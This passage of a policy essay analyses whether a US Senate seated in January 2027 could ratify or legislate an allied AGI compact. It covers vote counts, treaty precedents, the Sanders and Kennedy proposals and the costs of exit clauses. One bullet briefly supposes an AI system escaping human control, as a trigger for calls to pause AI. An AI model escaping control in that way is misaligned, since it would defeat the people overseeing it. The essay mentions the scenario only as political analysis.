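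Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was then promoting a "single set of global principles and standards" for AI, which Trump dismissed as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. By 11 October the White House had withdrawn its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who was about to argue in a speech that Britain should develop more technology itself.

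The rules remained unsettled after the reversal. By mid-October, the administration had not published its framework for approving new models. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear whether companies could share models with foreign governments. In Shenzhen in November, Trump again rejected any international control of the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

Neither restriction broke an American promise, because no agreement guaranteed the allies access. Britain waited 12 years for full atomic cooperation to resume. In 2026, officials cut off access in a day and restored it within weeks, without any vote. Although an ally can recover quickly from a decision like that, it cannot plan for one. Even a modest compact on access would therefore have to limit the President's use of export controls, perhaps by requiring notice, a stated reason and an exemption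 for allies that had met the agreed safeguards.

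## Could an allied AGI compact win approval from the Senate that sits from January 2027?

A compact that limited the President's power to cut allies off from American AI, or that shared control of AGI with them, would need votes in Congress, which changed hands in November 2026. Democrats won nine Republican seats and will hold 56 of the Senate's 100 from January 2027, counting the independents who sit with them. The eighth was Mississippi, which had last elected a Democratic senator in 1982 (CBS News, *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset*, 2026). The ninth was Alaska, where Mary Peltola beat Dan Sullivan in a race decided two weeks after Election Day (CBS News, *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election*, 2026). Donald Trump will be President for the new Senate's full two years.

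### Eleven Republicans

With all senators present, a treaty needs 67 votes. If all 56 Democrats voted for it, 11 of the 44 Republicans would have to join them. In the outgoing Senate, 20 of the 53 Republicans would have had to join the Democrats.

The table applies the share of Republicans who voted for each of five earlier treaties to the 44 Republicans in the new Senate. It assumes that every Democrat votes yes.

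| Treaty | Republicans in favour | Same share of 44 | Total votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 53% | 23 | 79 | Passes |
| Kigali Amendment, 2022 | 44% | 19 | 75 | Passes |
| New START, 2010 | 33% | 15 | 71 | Passes |
| Disabilities convention, 2012 | 17% | 8 | 64 | Fails by 3 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999 | 7% | 3 | 59 | Fails by 8 |

Most of the senators whose votes produced these percentages have left the Senate. Of the 13 Republicans who voted for New START, only Lisa Murkowski of Alaska will be in the new Senate. Susan Collins of Maine, who also voted for it, lost her seat in November (Financial Express, 2026). Democrats may not be unanimous. In *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* (Greene, 2026), Gregory Wawro, a political scientist at Columbia University, says they would not all "vote in lockstep". Supporters would need another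 Republican for each Democrat who voted no.

A bigger difficulty is that all five treaties came to a vote under Democratic Presidents. Only Trump can send the Senate a treaty in 2027 or 2028, so the count would start with Republicans instead of Democrats. If all 44 Republicans supported an agreement he had made, it would need 23 Democrats to reach 67 votes. If ten Republicans refused, it would need 33.

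Republicans would probably follow Trump, and he might also have the advantage that Kreps and colleagues described for hawkish Presidents. Democrats voted almost unanimously for the nuclear treaties of Nixon, Reagan and George W. Bush, so 23 of their votes would be possible. But a compact in which the United States held most of the votes would put Trump's officials in charge of a joint AGI project, and Democrats who distrust him might see that as the main danger. They could also wait, since a Democrat will chair the Foreign Relations Committee and a Democratic majority leader will decide which treaties reach the floor.

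### A statute and the President's veto

A bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. The New Republic's *Why I'm Nervous as Hell* says they might need five, because John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, might not vote with his party. It predicts that Democrats will almost never get the fourth Republican, since whoever cast the 60th vote for a Democratic bill would face a well-financed challenger in the next primary. But it is an opinion piece about issues such as health subsidies and the minimum wage. The parties have been less clearly divided on AI, and a bill to give Britain or Japan secure access to American models might not look like a Democratic priority.

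Democrats could also end the filibuster with a simple majority. Indivisible, a progressive campaign group, wants them to do it on the first day of the session, according to Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era* (2026), but Greene found current and incoming Democratic senators divided. Trump can veto whatever they pass, and Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) points out that this could make even the most sweeping change ineffective until 2029.

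Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats had won at least 259 House seats by late November, with three races still open (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026), so they would need between 28 and 31 House Republicans. They would also need 11 Republican senators, the same number as for a treaty.

| Route | Republican senators needed, if all Democrats agree | Republican representatives needed | What it needs from Trump |
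|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 11 | None | He must make it, submit it and ratify it |
| Statute, with the filibuster | 4 | None | He must sign it or let it become law |
| Statute, without the filibuster | None | None | He must sign it or let it become law |
| Statute over his veto | 11 | 28 to 31 | Nothing to pass it, but he would carry it out |

Congress overrode only one of Trump's vetoes in his first term, in January 2021, to pass the annual defence bill. That bill is the most likely way to pass a law on allied access, because Congress passes one every year and members attach other measures to it, as they did with the 2023 law on leaving NATO. By overriding a veto, Congress could exempt named allies from export controls against Trump's wishes, but it could not make him negotiate a compact with them.

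### What senators have asked for

The most prominent proposal in the Senate would stop AGI rather than share it. On 13 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, called on Trump to negotiate a "comprehensive treaty" with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he compared it to the 1987 treaty between Reagan and Gorbachev. But Moscow gave up more than the United States did in that treaty, whereas a pause on AI would set back the leading country most. Chang Jun Yan, who teaches military studies in Singapore, told the BBC that an AI deal between Washington and Beijing would be "next to impossible".

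Ten days later Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. They use the word more narrowly than Trump does, but their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which includes AGI as most people define it. Building AGI with allies would therefore be a crime under the bill, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and "allied coordination", but only to prevent such systems anywhere in the world.

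The Senate has not acted on the bill since sending it to the Commerce Committee in September. In a speech on 2 December, Sanders declared AI a national emergency, though only a President can do so formally, and he plans to reintroduce the bill in January (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). He is also in line to chair the committee on health, education, labour and pensions, which would let him hold hearings on AI and jobs, but that committee does not handle treaties. *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) names one incoming senator who has backed similar proposals, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan. If a handful of Democrats held firmly to a ban, a compact to build AGI together would need as many extra Republican votes.

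John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed something much smaller, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to give it a "kill switch". Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul thought an open-ended requirement might cover search engines and medical software, Anews reported. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy declined because he thought another study would cause delay.

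The Senate never voted on the bill, so the episode does not establish how many senators would support it. But it gives some idea of how far a worried Republican will go. Kennedy's bill would leave the switch with the company that built the system, and he stressed that the federal government would not hold it. Under the joint project that Forethought proposes, the leaders of eight foreign governments, including the Dutch government, would have access to such switches. A senator who does not want the US government to have a switch is unlikely to give one to foreign leaders.

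Voters might support limits on AI, but pollsters have mostly asked them about danger and data centres. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites polls in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 70% opposed AI data centres in their area. Voters also passed 46 of 47 local measures to restrict data centres in November. Neither poll asked about allies. Opposition to data centres might help a compact that placed half of them abroad, though a senator would then have to explain why the country's most important machines were in another country.

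### What the White House has offered

Trump responded to fears about AI on the same Sunday that Sanders called for a treaty. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, adding that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way.

At the end of September Trump signed an accord with the heads of the main AI companies. They promised to track what their models can do, bring in outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the checks. Trump called the accord morally binding and praised self-regulation. In early December the companies committed to hiring the auditors by the end of the year, and they want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). According to the same report, Trump does not share some experts' fear of losing control of AI and says nobody can put a brake on the technology.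 In October he created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the US ahead in AI.

His agreements with allies take the same approach. The San Francisco declaration commits its signatories to stronger safeguards against the theft of sensitive AI technology (Business Today, *Nvidia chip row effect?*), but gives allies no right to use it.

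Trump has so far preferred promises that no court can enforce, at home and abroad. But his officials change course quickly on narrower questions, as they did in both of the 2026 disputes over access. An ally could reasonably hope to persuade this White House to grant it better access, but not a vote on how the United States trains its models.

### Three designs

The conditions that earlier treaties met or failed can be applied to three designs for an agreement.

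A declaration would list shared aims, such as protecting models from theft and giving trusted partners access, without creating any legal duty. An access law would let the President give allies monitored access to American models if they met security standards, and would require him to give notice and a reason before cutting off an ally. A voting treaty would set up a joint project whose members vote on training runs and on how to use the results, as Forethought suggests.

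In the table, "met" means the design satisfies the condition by its nature, and "possible" means negotiators or events could satisfy it. "Unmet" means the design or present evidence counts against it.

| Condition | Declaration | Access law | Voting treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States can block decisions | Met | Met | Possible |
| It can leave on a year's notice or less | Met | Possible | Possible |
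| Others have to change more | Unmet | Met | Unmet |
| Common foreign enemy | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Leading senators help to shape it | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Military or industry support | Possible | Possible | Unmet |
| Senior senators of both parties in favour | Possible | Possible | Unmet |
| The President accepts conditions | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| No foreign authority inside the country | Met | Met | Unmet |
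| Refusing would be costly | Unmet | Possible | Possible |

The declaration needs no Senate vote, so its gaps hardly matter. Trump could sign one immediately, and he has already signed several. But he or any successor could ignore it at any time.

The access law has no unmet condition. AI companies have a commercial interest in it, and Anthropic objected publicly when the government ordered it to cut off foreign users in June. The armed forces are harder to predict, because they might welcome allies having the same tools or worry that the allies' security is too weak. Both parties could support the law, since Republicans want to sell American technology and Democrats want to repair alliances. But nobody with influence over undecided senators has endorsed it yet, and the test ban failed partly because it lacked such an endorsement.

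Trump would be the main obstacle to an access law, because it would take away a power he used twice in 2026. Congress could get around this by starting the limits on 20 January 2029, when his successor takes office. A President gives up less by signing a restriction on the next one, and with the 2028 election undecided, senators in both parties could imagine it restraining a President from the other party. Biden accepted the limit on leaving NATO in 2023, when Trump was the future President most likely to test it. The delay would leave allies without the protection for two years, and they might need it during that time.

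The voting treaty does badly on the conditions that seem closest to necessary for Senate approval. Companies have accepted the idea of some limits, and OpenAI has described raising limits on AI's abilities step by step as safety methods improve. But TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that AI companies' valuations depend on expectations of further breakthroughs. A joint project might suit the one company it hired, but it would stop all the others from training frontier models on their own. The Defense Department would have to rely on a system that foreign governments could switch off.

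The compact also has no obvious coalition of supporters across the two parties. Sanders and those who agree with him would oppose a project to build AGI, Paul objects even to a domestic shutdown rule, and Trump's supporters would have to accept what he calls globalism. The table does not show whether rejecting the compact would hurt the United States, because that depends on whether allies would withhold chip-making machines. If they did, some senators would switch to yes, but others would be angry enough to vote no on principle.

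The number of entries is a poor guide, because the Law of the Sea Convention scored well and never got a full Senate vote. As a rough judgement, a voting treaty has almost no chance of approval before 2029, and an access law has perhaps a one in ten chance. Most of the uncertainty about the access law is whether Trump would sign it.

### Would an emergency change the votes?

Senators have moved quickly when they felt threatened, as they did on atomic sharing after Sputnik and on NATO's enlargement after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Senate of 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to a compact's chances. In 1935 the Senate rejected membership in the World Court, but ten years later it approved the UN Charter.

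Sanders argues that the emergency has begun. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that his December speech listed disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and an outage of several days in a classified communications system at the National Security Agency. He also cited the British prime minister, who said there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If attacks like these got much worse, governments that share intelligence would have good reason to share defensive AI too.

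But past alarms have led Congress to opposite conclusions, depending on the cause.

- When a rival caught up, Congress shared more, as it did with Britain in 1958.
- When secrets leaked or safeguards failed, Washington shared less, as it did after the spy cases of 1946 and 1950 and in the June order against Anthropic.
- If an AI system escaped human control, many senators would want a pause. The partner they needed for that would be China, which has the other large AI industry, and an agreement with allies alone would not be enough.

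The prospects for an allied compact clearly improve only if a rival catches up, which American policy aims to prevent. People who expect the United States to keep its lead therefore have a strong case that it will not share control, and they can cite the 1946 Act and Trump's remarks as evidence.

Intelsat is the best evidence against them. The United States shared satellites it could have built alone, partly because it needed other countries' ground stations. Today it needs Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips, but it buys both, so it has no reason to offer control as well. That could change if the suppliers acted together. A sudden emergency might also lead a President to do as Roosevelt did and promise allies a say by executive agreement, which senators would learn of only later.

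### What escape clauses cost the allies

American negotiators would want to reassure senators with an exit clause, a veto or a time limit. Each of these would give the allies less, and some would win more Senate votes than others.

An exit clause matters to an ally because the ally would need time to replace what it lost. For example, an ally that uses American models to run its hospitals and defend its networks might need three years to build a substitute.

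| If the United States decides to leave | Access continues for | Time without a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | Nothing | 3 years |
| Six months' notice, as in the ABM Treaty | 6 months | 2 years 6 months |
| One year's notice | 1 year | 2 years |
| One year's notice, then two years' use of existing models | 3 years | None |

The United States would give up little by letting the ally keep using existing models, because models become outdated quickly and it would be withholding the new ones. The ally could keep its hospitals running, though its network defences would fall behind attackers with newer systems.

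The compact could also bar withdrawal for its first four years, as the Paris Agreement did. If an access law took effect in January 2028 on those terms, the United States could not leave before January 2032, in the last year of the next President's term. Easy exit terms made no visible difference to whether earlier treaties passed, so a negotiator who offers senators a quick way out may weaken the allies' assurance without winning any votes. Even with a minimum term, a later Congress could repeal the law, and a President could stop cooperating without leaving, as several have done at the WTO.

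A veto probably does win votes, at least where a joint body could commit American forces. How much it harms allies depends on what happens when the United States uses it. If members must agree to access each year before it begins, an American veto ends it, but if access continues until members agree to stop it, a veto only blocks changes. The WTO made rulings binding unless every member rejected them, and the access law could use a similar default. The President could suspend an ally's access in an emergency, but the suspension would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it. That limit would not have shortened the June restrictions, which lasted 18 days for one model, so allies would also need an exemption from orders aimed at foreigners in general.

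Time limits might reassure senators who share Schlesinger's objection to permanent promises, but a fixed end date could hurt an ally. A five-year agreement that began in 2028 would expire in 2033. If AGI arrived in 2032, the ally would have to renegotiate when the American lead was most valuable and its own bargaining power was lowest. Forethought's draft largely avoids this problem by starting its five-year limit when AGI arrives. But members would then have to decide whether AGI had arrived, and the country with the most votes would also have the most to gain from the decision.
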